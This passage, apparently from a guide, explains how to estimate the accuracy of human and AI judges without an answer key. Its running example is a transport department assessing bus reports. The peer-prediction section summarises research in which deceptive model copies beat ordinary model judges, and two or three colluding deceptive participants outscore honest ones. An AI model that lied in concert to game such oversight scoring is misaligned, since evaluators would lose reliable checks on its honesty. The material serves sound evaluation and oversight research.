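Neither figure shows how accurate the judges are. When two judges disagree about whether a claim is good, exactly one of them is right, so the 20 disagreements give them an average of 10 right verdicts each. On the 80 claims where they agree, they could both be right every time or wrong every time, so their average accuracy could be anything from 10% to 90%.

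### When disagreement is not error

Some disagreement comes from real differences of view, as when the engineer finds the winter section clear and an official finds it baffling.

People also differ on questions that seem to have a single answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used pairs of sentences for which 100 people had each decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One such pair could be "A man is holding a dog's lead" and "The man owns his dog". Kohli picked 1,000 pairs, drawn equally from those with low, medium and high disagreement. Only 179 of them had an answer that at least 80 of the 100 people chose. Earlier research that Kohli cites found that such disagreement is systematic and not just carelessness.

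The department can test for this by giving its judges some of the same claims again a month later. If the engineer and the official each repeat their original verdicts, they probably hold different views. If their verdicts change, they may have been careless, or the criterion may be too vague.

### How often models make the same mistakes

High agreement can be misleading too, because judges may share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions with known answers. Across 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have given 33%. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

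Random picking is a low standard, because both people and models choose some wrong options more often than others. But this doesn't easily explain a few of the matches. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, and the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. When more accurate models made mistakes, those mistakes were also more alike, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

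Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. This gave weaker models scores that were too high, because the judge accepted any wrong answer that matched its own. Models better than the judge got scores that were too low, because the judge marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap in models' errors on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but the others often outvoted it.

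### Nine judges worth two

Kohli converted this overlap into a number of *effective votes*, meaning the number of independent judges who would provide as much information as the panel. The panel had nine models from seven families. A model made an "error" if it disagreed with the majority of the 100 people. The formula uses the number of judges, *k*, and the average correlation between two judges' errors, *φ*:

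effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

If the judges' errors were unrelated, their correlation (φ) would be 0 and nine judges would count as nine independent votes. At a correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only about 2.6 independent votes (1 / 0.391).

The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with about 94% in a simulation of nine equally accurate but independent judges. All nine models chose the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. The panel was therefore more reliable when it was unanimous than when it was divided, but far less reliable than nine independent judges who all agreed.

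The best single model scored 71.8%, almost the same as the panel, and on Kohli's three other datasets the best model beat the panel. But without an answer key nobody knows which model is best, so these results don't quite count against using a panel. The average model in the main test scored about 67.5%, so the panel was 4.5 points better, on average, than a model chosen at random.

The answer key was only a majority opinion, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable minority readings, but this explains little of the overlap in their errors. The nine models were worth 2.7 independent votes on the 179 items where people mostly agreed, and 2.0 in a separate test with fixed right answers.

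Choosing the best model from each family did not help. The seven judges chosen this way were worth 1.9 votes, and in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Kohli estimates that ten people's answers would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, though the comparison is rough because it treats the people as interchangeable. Shi and colleagues found that a model's errors overlap less with people's than with another model's, so adding a person to a panel of models will probably help more than adding another model.

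The nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the department should not assume that its own panel is worth exactly 2.2 votes. It also can't calculate its own figure from the bus report, because the formula requires knowing which verdicts are wrong.

### Inferring accuracy from the pattern of agreement

Agreement between two judges is a poor measure of their accuracy, but with three or more judges, researchers can estimate each one's accuracy if the judges' errors are unrelated. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the standard method in 1979.

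In a simplified version, verdicts are yes or no, and each judge is equally accurate on good and bad claims. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are p and q and their errors are unrelated, they agree at a rate of pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Doubling that rate and subtracting 1 gives (2p − 1)(2q − 1). A judge with accuracy p has an *edge* of 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. So any two judges' agreement rate gives the product of their edges.

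Suppose the engineer, an official and a model check many claims and agree at these rates:

| Pair | Agreement | Product of their edges |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer and official | 74% | 0.48 |
| Engineer and model | 66% | 0.32 |
| Official and model | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of the engineer's edge: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The engineer's edge is therefore 0.8, an accuracy of 90%. Dividing the first two products by 0.8 gives edges of 0.6 for the official and 0.4 for the model, or accuracies of 80% and 70%.

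The same agreement rates also fit accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, so the department has to assume that its judges are usually better than chance.

The full Dawid-Skene method allows for more than two verdicts and for judges who are, for example, better at spotting good claims than bad ones. It works in rounds:

1. Take the majority verdict on each claim as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate how often each judge gives each verdict when the provisional answer is "good", and how often when it is "bad".
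3. Use these estimates to work out the probability of each answer again, so that the more reliable judges count for more.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

This method needs a lot of data when the rating scale is long, because it fills in a table for each judge with a row and a column for every point on the scale (Ahn, 2026). A ten-point scale needs 100 entries per judge, so a few hundred reports leave only a few observations per entry. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) proposes an alternative that treats the scale as ordered and needs only about ten numbers per judge: one for how well the judge distinguishes better work from worse, and nine for how strictly the judge uses the scale. On three benchmarks, its combined scores matched human ratings more closely than those from the other methods Ahn tested. But it still assumes that judges' errors are unrelated once the quality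 of the item is taken into account.

### How shared errors break the method

The same calculation gives very different results if a second model that always gives the same verdict as the first replaces the official. The engineer is still right on 90% of claims and each model on 70%. The engineer agrees with each model 66% of the time, and the models agree with each other 100% of the time, so the products are 0.32, 0.32 and 1.

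| Judge | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 90% | 66% |
| First model | 70% | 100% |
| Second model | 70% | 100% |

The models look perfect because the method treats every match between them as independent confirmation, and the engineer, who is the best judge, looks like the worst. This happens even when the models' errors aren't identical. If the two models agreed on 90% of claims, the method would estimate accuracy at 68% for the engineer and 95% for each model.

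Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, argue that model judges often violate the independence assumption because they share training data, designs, instructions and typical failures. In their example with three judges, a method that assumes independence gives the wrong answer a probability close to 1, even though it uses the correct accuracy for each judge. They also prove that adding more judges doesn't always fix the problem. Their method estimates which judges tend to vote together and gives less weight to repeated opinions. It did better than the older methods on three real datasets.

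In Kohli's tests, Dawid-Skene did slightly worse than a plain majority vote on one dataset (70.7% against 72.0%), slightly better on another and about the same on the other two. It never closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

A few trusted answers can make estimates of reliability more accurate. In *Evaluating Multiple Models Using Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) estimated models' performance from 20 to 100 labelled items combined with 1,000 unlabelled ones. Their error was about a fifth of what it was with the labelled items alone.

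### People and models as references for each other

In an earlier paper, *Poor-Supervised Evaluation for SuperLLM via Mutual Consistency*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024) proposed treating people and models the same way. They wanted to rank models on tasks where human labels might be wrong or missing, and started by observing that students can get an idea of how they did in an exam by comparing answers.

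The comparison works because a strong model will agree with the reference more often than a weak one when the reference is right, and the two should agree with it equally often when it is wrong. Yuan and colleagues proved that agreement with a single reference ranks models correctly if there are unlimited questions, the reference does better than guessing, and its answers are independent of the models' answers.

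Real models don't meet the third condition. On one set of mathematics problems, models from the same family agreed with each other more than their accuracy alone would explain. Scores based on one randomly chosen reference model had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the models' true accuracy. The researchers therefore used every model as a reference for the others, gave more weight to those that seemed stronger and gradually removed the weakest. The correlation rose to 0.97 on these problems and averaged 0.98 across three kinds of task.

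When human labels were available, the researchers treated the person as one more participant whose answers might be wrong. With about 20 reading questions, the ranking based on one person's labels correlated at 0.92 with the true ranking, and adding the models as references raised the correlation to 0.96. With 200 questions, the person's labels alone reached 0.98, so the models could add little.

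These correlations are impressive, but the 16 models varied widely in ability, which makes ranking easier. The department would more often need to compare two similar models, and one could win only because it shares the reference models' errors.

### When specialists can only rule answers out

Sometimes a person cannot give the right answer but can confidently reject a wrong one. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, give the example of a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient but knows that the illness is not cardiovascular. They show how to estimate a model's accuracy from such rejections.

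Suppose a department's buses keep stopping in cold weather, and each breakdown has exactly one of four causes: the battery, the heater, the motor or the charger. A model names a cause for each breakdown. The department has a specialist in each system, but nobody who understands all four. For each breakdown, the department picks a specialist at random and asks only whether that specialist's system was the cause. If the battery specialist says no, that rules out the battery.

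Let K be the number of options and A the model's accuracy. The estimate follows in four steps:

1. When the model is right, it never picks the ruled-out option, provided the specialist is right.
2. When the model is wrong, which happens at a rate of 1 − A, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options.
3. The ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of those K − 1 options, so the model has picked it with probability 1 / (K − 1).
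4. The model therefore picks the ruled-out option at a rate of (1 − A) / (K − 1).

Rearranging gives the formula:

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × rate at which the model picks the ruled-out option

If the model picks the ruled-out cause in 10% of breakdowns, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10 = 70%. Counting only those picks as errors would give 90%, because it misses the cases where the model picked one of the other two wrong causes.

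The third step depends on choosing the specialist at random. If specialists could choose which breakdowns to comment on and ruled out only obviously wrong causes, the model would rarely pick those causes, so its accuracy would look too high. If it never picked a ruled-out cause, the formula would give 100%, whatever the model's true accuracy. Specialists' mistakes make the estimate too low. With four options, the formula counts three errors each time a specialist wrongly rejects a cause that the model correctly named.

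This method also needs more labels, because a ruled-out option gives the department less information than the right answer would. With K options and accuracy A, it needs 1 + (K − 2) / A times as many labels to be as precise as full answers, or about 3.9 times as many with four options and 70% accuracy. With 100 ruled-out options, the estimate of 70% would have a standard error of 9 points, so the true figure could easily be 55% or 85%.

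Yin and colleagues tested the formula on benchmarks with known answers. On US medical exam questions, 300 ruled-out options gave an average estimate of 92.7% over three runs, the same figure that the full answer key gave. The method did much worse when the model had to match Japanese financial reports to one of 16 industries. The model was right only about a fifth of the time, and the estimates had a standard deviation of 16 points. Combining ruled-out options with some full answers made the estimates steadier.

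The researchers produced the ruled-out options from the answer keys instead of asking specialists, so the tests support the mathematics but don't show how often a cardiologist would wrongly rule out heart disease. The method also needs a fixed list of options with exactly one right answer. If a weak battery and a faulty heater together stopped a bus, both specialists might truthfully say that their system was not the cause on its own.

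### Giving credit for predicting other answers

*Peer prediction* scores an answer by how much it helps a third party predict others' answers. Economists developed it to get people to answer honestly when nobody could check their answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to AI models.

In a talk about the paper, Qiu and colleagues introduced the idea with a puzzle. How many times does a circle of radius 1 turn as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3? The right answer is 4, not the obvious 3, because following a curved path adds a turn. The person who set this problem for a US college entrance exam in 1982 got it wrong.

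Suppose the answer to a puzzle is 4, but most people say 3. Someone who knows the answer can probably guess that most people will get it wrong this way, while someone who believes the answer is 3 has no reason to expect anyone to say 4. So a person who can't solve the puzzle could ask everyone for their own answer and a prediction of other people's answers, then trust those who predict others' answers well but whose own answers others fail to predict.

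But that scheme is easy to cheat. A participant could predict others honestly but answer at random, making its own answers impossible to predict. Qiu and colleagues therefore ask participants only for their answers and leave the predicting to another model. They call this model the "expert", but "predictor" is a clearer name because the model can be much weaker than the participants.

The predictor estimates the probability of Bob's answer twice, before and after reading Alice's. Alice's score for that pair is:

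score = log(probability of Bob's answer after reading Alice's) − log(probability before)

The calculation is repeated for every other participant and every predictor, and Alice's scores are added up. Predictors earn points for giving accurate probabilities.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are models that explain in writing why a bus lost range in winter. These are the predictor's invented probabilities for Bob's and Carol's answers:

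| | Bob's answer | Carol's answer | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading Alice's answer | 20% | 10% | |
| After an honest answer from Alice | 50% | 15% | 0.92 + 0.41 = 1.32 |
| After a made-up answer from Alice | 10% | 9% | −0.69 − 0.11 = −0.80 |

With natural logarithms, the honest answer earns log(50/20) + log(15/10), or about 1.32 points. The made-up answer loses 0.80 points because it makes the predictor assign a lower probability to what Bob and Carol wrote. Calculating these scores doesn't require knowing why the bus lost range. Real answers are hundreds of words long, so the probability of any exact text is tiny, but the formula uses only the ratio by which that probability changes.

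### What the theorem guarantees

Qiu and colleagues build on an existing theorem about this kind of scoring. The theorem assumes that all participants and predictors share the same beliefs about how people's answers are related, such as how likely Bob is to blame the heater if Alice does. Then no participant can expect to gain by answering dishonestly if everyone else is honest. Each participant's expected score is also at least as high when everyone is honest as in any other stable arrangement.

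"At least as high" allows ties. If all participants swapped "yes" and "no", and the predictor knew it, their answers would predict each other just as well and earn the same scores. The theorem is also about honesty rather than correctness, so a model that mistakenly believes the small circle turns three times does best by saying so.

### Experiments with weak predictors

The most surprising results come from using small predictors to help assess much larger models. The researchers used about 37,000 questions in 85 subjects and looked at the known answers only to measure the results. In one experiment, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give false answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. With a predictor of only 135 million parameters, the second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary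 model judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

In other tests, honest and deceptive copies of the same model answered the same questions. Ordinary model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction could still distinguish the honest copies from the deceptive ones when the copies were more than 100 times larger than the predictor.

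The researchers explain that a capable predictor can work out the answer alone, so Alice's answer makes little difference. A weak predictor relies on Alice more, so an honest answer helps it more and a false one harms it more.

The pattern is uneven, though. A predictor with 360 million parameters gave the honest copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the higher score on 78.5% of questions. A predictor with 3 billion parameters did so on only 44.3%, which is worse than chance, but one with 7 billion did so on 74.1%.

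Detecting deliberate lies is also different from recognising right answers. In a test with four models of up to 8 billion parameters, scores from a half-billion-parameter predictor correlated with correctness at 0.19. With predictors of 3 and 7 billion parameters, the correlation was negative (−0.04 and −0.16), so wrong answers tended to score slightly higher. An ordinary model judge with 7 billion parameters did best, at 0.24. All these correlations are low partly because each answer is either right or wrong while the scores vary continuously. Still, if a capable judge is available, these results suggest that using it directly is better.

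### Collusion, misconceptions and differing beliefs

The theorem covers the case where one participant lies and the others are honest. If several lie in similar ways, their answers can help predict each other. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four participants with a 7-billion-parameter predictor. A single deceptive participant scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored better than the honest ones. With a much smaller predictor, honest answers still scored higher when two of the four participants were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

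This can happen without models planning together. If three models learned the same false claim about battery life in training, their answers will predict one another's, much as the two identical models made each other look perfect in the Dawid-Skene example. The researchers got similar results with models from different families and equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. But they had instructed the deceptive models to lie, and independently invented lies may have less in common than answers based on a widespread misconception.

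The circle puzzle shows how a common misconception could outscore the correct answer. Suppose nearly everyone answers 3, and the predictor initially gives each participant a 60% chance of doing so. Reading another answer of 3 raises this to 90%, which earns 0.41 points for each participant who said 3. Reading the correct answer, 4, without an explanation lowers it to 40% and loses 0.41 points. If the correct answer comes with an explanation of why people are tempted to say 3, the probability might rise to 80% and earn 0.29 points, which is still less than the wrong answer earns.

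Results by subject give some support to this worry. The average peer-prediction score correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics and biology (about 0.8), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02) and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56). The researchers suggest that prior beliefs differ less in science and mathematics. Whatever the reason, the department should be more willing to use the method for a calculation of battery range than for a claim about how passengers behave.

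The theorem also assumes that everyone has the same expectations, which real people and models do not. A second theorem drops this assumption and shows that honesty remains nearly the best strategy if there are many participants and many predictors, all drawn from the same varied population. The numbers needed for this guarantee can be large. For a question with four options and fairly similar beliefs (a value of 1 for the two measures of variation combined), about 720 participants and 720 predictors are enough to limit the expected gain from lying to 0.1 with 95% confidence. Fewer may work in practice, as the experiments with small groups suggest.

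Valuable private knowledge may also go unrewarded. Suppose only the depot manager knows that the grid connection is delayed. If nobody else's answer reflects the delay, the manager's answer doesn't help predict theirs and gets a low score. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large, diverse group, so that participants can't be sure they are the only ones who know something. They also propose including people as well as models. They describe these remedies for private knowledge and collusion as heuristics more than robust solutions.

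### What each method assumes

| Method | What it estimates | What it assumes in place of an answer key | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance | Nothing, unless someone treats agreement as accuracy | Shared errors, real differences of view, very common verdicts |
| Dawid-Skene | Each judge's accuracy and the likely answers | Judges are usually better than chance, and their errors are unrelated | Similar models that confirm each other's mistakes |
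| Mutual consistency | A ranking of models | The references are better than chance and don't share the models' errors | Models from the same family, or too few questions |
| Ruled-out options | A model's accuracy | There is one right answer on a fixed list, and reliable specialists get their questions at random | Specialists who choose what to reject, or reject the right answer |
| Peer prediction | How honest and informative an answer is | Participants and predictors have similar beliefs, or there are very many of them, and participants don't collude | Common misconceptions, deceptive majorities, facts that only one participant knows |

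The department can make some of these assumptions more likely to hold. It can assign each question to a specialist at random, as the ruled-out-option method requires. It can also keep judges from seeing each other's verdicts and give them different sources, so that one misleading winter trial does not affect them all. But it cannot confirm from the verdicts alone that the judges' errors are unrelated. If two models agree on nearly everything, the department should count them as little more than one judge until someone has checked a sample of the claims they agree on.

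## Testing the procedure on items whose answers are known

The department can look for errors that its judges share by slipping in some items whose answers it already knows. A small collection of such items is called a *gold set*, and it is used to test judges rather than replace them. The test should cover the whole procedure. If the engineer will read a model's critique before a chair decides, the test should include the engineer, the critique and the chair.

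### Hidden answers, planted faults and known-good work

The simplest items are claims from old reports that specialists have already checked. The department can mix forty of these with new claims without telling the judges which are which, since people may take more care when they recognise a test.

It can also plant faults, as researchers did when they inserted bugs for the critic experiments. Someone takes a sound winter section and enters Fahrenheit temperatures as Celsius, cites a trial of a smaller bus, or deletes the paragraph on heaters. The best faults to copy are ones that people missed in past reports, because faults invented for a test are often more obvious.

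The test set also needs good work that is not labelled as good, like METR's human-written controls, because a judge that rejected everything would catch every planted fault. If a judge reports a fault in a supposedly good section, someone should check whether the fault is real before counting it as a false alarm.

A similar method tests whether a judge can rank outputs correctly. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) took Claude Sonnet's answers to an exam and corrected some of the wrong ones to simulate two models that were 5 and 10 points more accurate. When they marked all three sets against GPT-4's answers, which were 84% right, the improved versions ranked below the original. The department could make three versions of a good report, with zero, two and five faults, and check whether its judges rank them correctly.

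It should be clear where the trusted answers came from. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a test set of 54 code-quality items. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. As the paper acknowledges, agreement with these labels is mostly agreement with a model. The department should also hold some gold items back for later testing. If it rewrites the judge's instructions after seeing mistakes on the other items, the judge's score on those items will be too high.

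### Comparing assisted non-experts with experts

*Sandwiching*, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, tests whether a procedure lets people judge work that is beyond them. It is named for the model's ability, which lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. Non-experts use the model to do or judge a task, without help from experts or materials written by them. When the non-experts are satisfied, the experts examine the result. If it is poor, the researchers change the procedure and start again. The aim is to find a procedure that works on the first attempt, so that people can eventually use it where no experts are available.

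The 2022 chatbot experiment by Bowman and colleagues was an early version that used answer keys in place of the experts. Some questions came from exams, many on specialist subjects, and others were about a 5,000-word story that people had five minutes to consult. The table gives accuracy in percent, with people's votes weighted by confidence.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 66.0 | 50.0 |
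| Model alone, best result | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The model closed half the gap between non-experts and experts on the exam questions and about four-fifths of it on the story questions. But the non-experts also need to know when they are right. The assisted group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 exam questions, but it was right on only 81% of them.

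Some features of the experiment make the results hard to generalise. The researchers excluded two of the ten participants because they had done better alone than the model and so didn't fit the design, but this made it harder to see cases where the model doesn't help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, but people judging the bus report won't have correct answers to check against.

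*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to open-ended work. People who may lack software expertise tell a model what program they want, and the model writes a requirements document. The paper measures success by how close the result under non-expert supervision comes to that under expert supervision. This task is more like the department's problem than a multiple-choice exam is, though the standard is the experts' judgment instead of an answer key.

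### Correcting a model judge's pass rate

A gold set can also correct a judge's results. Suppose a model judge passes 60% of 1,000 outputs. On the gold set, it passes 90% of the good items and fails 75% of the bad ones. If *t* is the true share of good outputs, the judge's passes come from two places:

1. It passes 90% of the good outputs, which make up 0.90 × *t* of the total.
2. It wrongly passes 25% of the bad ones, which make up 0.25 × (1 − *t*).
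3. Together these are the 60% it passed, so 0.60 = 0.25 + 0.65 × *t*.
4. Therefore *t* = 0.35 / 0.65, or about 54%.

About 538 outputs are good, and the judge passed 485 of them along with 115 bad ones. Rogan and Gladen published the general formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model judges:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + share of bad items it fails − 1) / (share of good items it passes + share of bad items it fails − 1)

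The corrected figure is less certain because the 90% and 75% are estimates too. If the gold set had 50 good and 50 bad items, the 95% range for the true pass rate would be about 42% to 66%, which includes the uncorrected 60%. With 500 of each, it would be about 48% to 60%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) concludes from its own data that 48 calibration items per condition are too few for a precise corrected result.

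The correction also needs a judge that can tell good items from bad ones. In the example, the denominator is 0.65, so an error of one percentage point in the judge's pass rate becomes an error of about 1.5 points in the corrected estimate. If the judge passed 60% of good items and failed 50% of bad ones, the denominator would be 0.10 and the same error would become ten points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this instability.

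The formula sometimes gives an impossible answer, such as a corrected rate of −8% if the judge passed only 20% of the outputs. This means that either chance has distorted the estimates or the judge behaves differently on the real outputs than on the gold set.

### Adding a few human verdicts to many model verdicts

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge without estimating its two error rates separately. People judge a random sample of the outputs, and the model judges everything. The estimate is:

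model's average on the unlabelled outputs + average of (person's verdict − model's verdict) on the labelled ones

Suppose people label 100 outputs, counting good as 1 and bad as 0, and the model passes 62% of another 1,000.

| | Person: good | Person: bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Model: good** | 49 | 11 |
| **Model: bad** | 5 | 35 |

People passed 54 of the 100 and the model passed 60, so the average difference is −6 points. The estimate is 62 − 6 = 56%. The human verdicts alone would give 54%, but the model passed slightly more of the other outputs, which suggests the sample was a little worse than the rest.

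The uncertainty has two parts, one from each average:

variance = (variance of the model's verdicts) / 1,000 + (variance of the differences) / 100 = 0.236 / 1,000 + 0.156 / 100 = 0.0018

The square root is about 4.2 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 8 points either way. With the human verdicts alone, the margin would be about 10 points. A refinement, PPI++, sets the weight given to the model. Here the weight would be 55% and the margin about 7 points, which is as precise as about 170 human verdicts without a model.

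The two corrections need different gold sets. The Rogan-Gladen formula needs only the judge's error rates from its gold set, so the set can contain planted faults and any mix of good and bad items, provided they resemble the real ones. The department can reuse those rates for another system's outputs if the judge makes mistakes on them equally often. Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the outputs from the system under test. If the engineer labelled only suspicious-looking outputs, the average difference would be wrong for the rest. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of this work assumes earlier answers don't influence which items people label, though some newer methods allow them to.

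Both methods treat the human verdicts as the truth, so neither can correct an error that the people and the model share.

### How many human verdicts a model can save

Dorner and colleagues worked out the most that any such correction could save, which depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Even with unlimited model verdicts, each human verdict is worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) human verdicts used alone. In the example above, ρ is 0.68, so 100 human verdicts would be worth at most about 186 used alone.

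Their main theorem says that this factor cannot exceed two when the judge is no better than the system it judges. The conditions are:

- Every true verdict and every model verdict is simply right or wrong.
- The labelled outputs are a random sample.
- The correction is unbiased, meaning that it gives the right answer on average.
- The judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the system's outputs are.

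To see why savings are small, suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge accepts five wrong answers and rejects five right ones. Half of the answers it rejects are right, so people learn little from its rejections. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and human verdicts is 0.44, so 100 human verdicts combined with the judge's are as informative as at most about 125 human verdicts alone.

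High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving or a correct ranking. A judge that passed every answer from this system would be right 90% of the time and save nothing. If the department knows only that a judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time for every system, it can't safely rank two systems unless their true scores differ by more than 20 points.

In tests on exam questions and chatbot answers, the factor exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. It was often well below two. Those models are old, but the theorem does not depend on which models people use.

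The theorem allows larger savings when judging is much easier than doing the work. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from two to four. Checking whether a source contains a diesel price is far easier than writing the bus report, so a model judge could save many human verdicts there. It will probably save fewer when judging whether a fifteen-year cost comparison is the right analysis. Judges that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts do somewhat better, but a similar limit applies to the standard correction.

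### Testing whether a model can take a person's place

The department may want to use a model in place of one of its human judges. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a way to decide when there is no answer key:

1. At least three people and the model judge the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The researchers leave out one person, such as the engineer. They count how often the model agrees with the remaining people at least as well as the engineer does, and how often the engineer agrees with them at least as well as the model does.
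3. They subtract a margin from the engineer's share, because human work costs more, and test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the result.
4. They repeat this for each person and adjust for having run several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose that on 100 claims the model fits the others better than the engineer does on 10, the engineer fits better on 15, and they tie on 75. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 85% and the engineer's is 90%. With the 20-point margin that Calderon and colleagues use for experts, the model wins clearly. With the 10-point margin they use for crowd workers, it doesn't, because a true gap of 10 points could easily produce these results. The department should therefore choose the margin before it sees the results. A generous margin for experts makes sense if their time is the main expense,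 but less so if mistakes could strand passengers.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed the test with some form of instructions. Results varied even within a task. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed for colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A model's passing the test on the cost table would therefore be little reason to let it replace the engineer on winter range.

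A successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), does not require the same people to judge every item. It repeatedly draws three human verdicts per item, replaces one at random with the model's, and measures how much agreement falls. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by at most a tenth. Of 201 combinations of 18 models and 20 datasets, 71 passed, or 95 when each model used its best instructions. About 100 items were often enough. Omar, Dror and colleagues recommend the test only when people agree with each other at least moderately above chance (0.2 on a scale like kappa's), because otherwise there is little shared judgment for the model to preserve.

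Both tests measure whether the model judges like the rest of the group. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts, a model that always gave the majority's answer would get the best possible score. A model would lose points for being the only judge to notice the Fahrenheit error. The tests can therefore justify replacing one of several similar judges, but testing the model on planted faults gives better evidence of whether it finds what people miss.

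### Will the results carry over?

An item usually has a known answer because someone was able to establish it, so such items are likely to be easier and more factual than the questions on which the department most needs help. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study found the model more helpful on factual questions about the stories than on questions of interpretation, where it more often invented details or relied on weak evidence. Known items can also be too hard, as with the adversarial claims in *DeepFact*, and then the test understates how well judges do.

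Even a modest difference can change the conclusion. The next table shows the earlier correction for a judge that passes 60% of all outputs and 90% of good ones, with different values for the share of bad outputs it fails.

| Share of bad outputs the judge fails | Corrected pass rate |
|---|---|
| 75% | 54% |
| 65% | 45% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 40% | 0% |

If the judge catches 75% of planted faults but only half of real ones, the department will estimate that 54% of outputs are good when only 25% are. A larger gold set of the same kind would make this wrong estimate look more precise. Shanmugam and colleagues cite a result that no one can estimate accuracy on unlabelled items without assuming something about how they differ from the labelled ones.

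Researchers often have to assume, without testing it, that accuracy rates measured on a test set carry over to the full set. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged whether items in different reviews of the same scientific paper were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones in the test set, and the researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. Unlike the full set, the test set included no pairs in which people had written both reviews. The researchers call the assumption that the rates carry over plausible but untested.

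The department can gather evidence about its own case by sorting the gold set by difficulty, for example by how long specialists needed for each item. If the judges catch 95% of easy faults, 93% of medium ones and 90% of hard ones, the department can reasonably expect a similar rate on slightly harder work. If the figures are 95%, 80% and 55%, the rate on slightly harder work may be lower than even 55%. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to include hard items, which is that as models' answers become more sophisticated, stronger judges are needed to assess them.

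It also helps to test on several subjects. The department could write its instructions using items about costs and charging, then test them on items about winter range. If the judge does much worse there, the department should estimate error rates separately for each kind of claim. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a correction that can do this. Reports from newer AI systems also need their own test, especially if the judge was trained on reports from older ones. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats this "future-proofing" as a separate question from a judge's ordinary accuracy.

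The most direct evidence comes from later outcomes. The judges can record today how likely it is that the first ten buses will complete route 12 throughout January, and the department can check in February. Outcomes can take a long time to observe, and some are never observed. If the department buys only the buses that its judges approve, it will not learn how the rejected ones would have performed. A short trial of a few rejected options would provide some of this missing evidence where it is safe and cheap enough.

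While it waits, the department can check how many verdicts would have to be wrong to change its decision. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, changing seven of 600 labels was enough to erase one difference between two conditions, while erasing another would have taken 50 changes. The second result deserves more trust, even though nobody knows how many labels were wrong.

### When experts reasonably disagree

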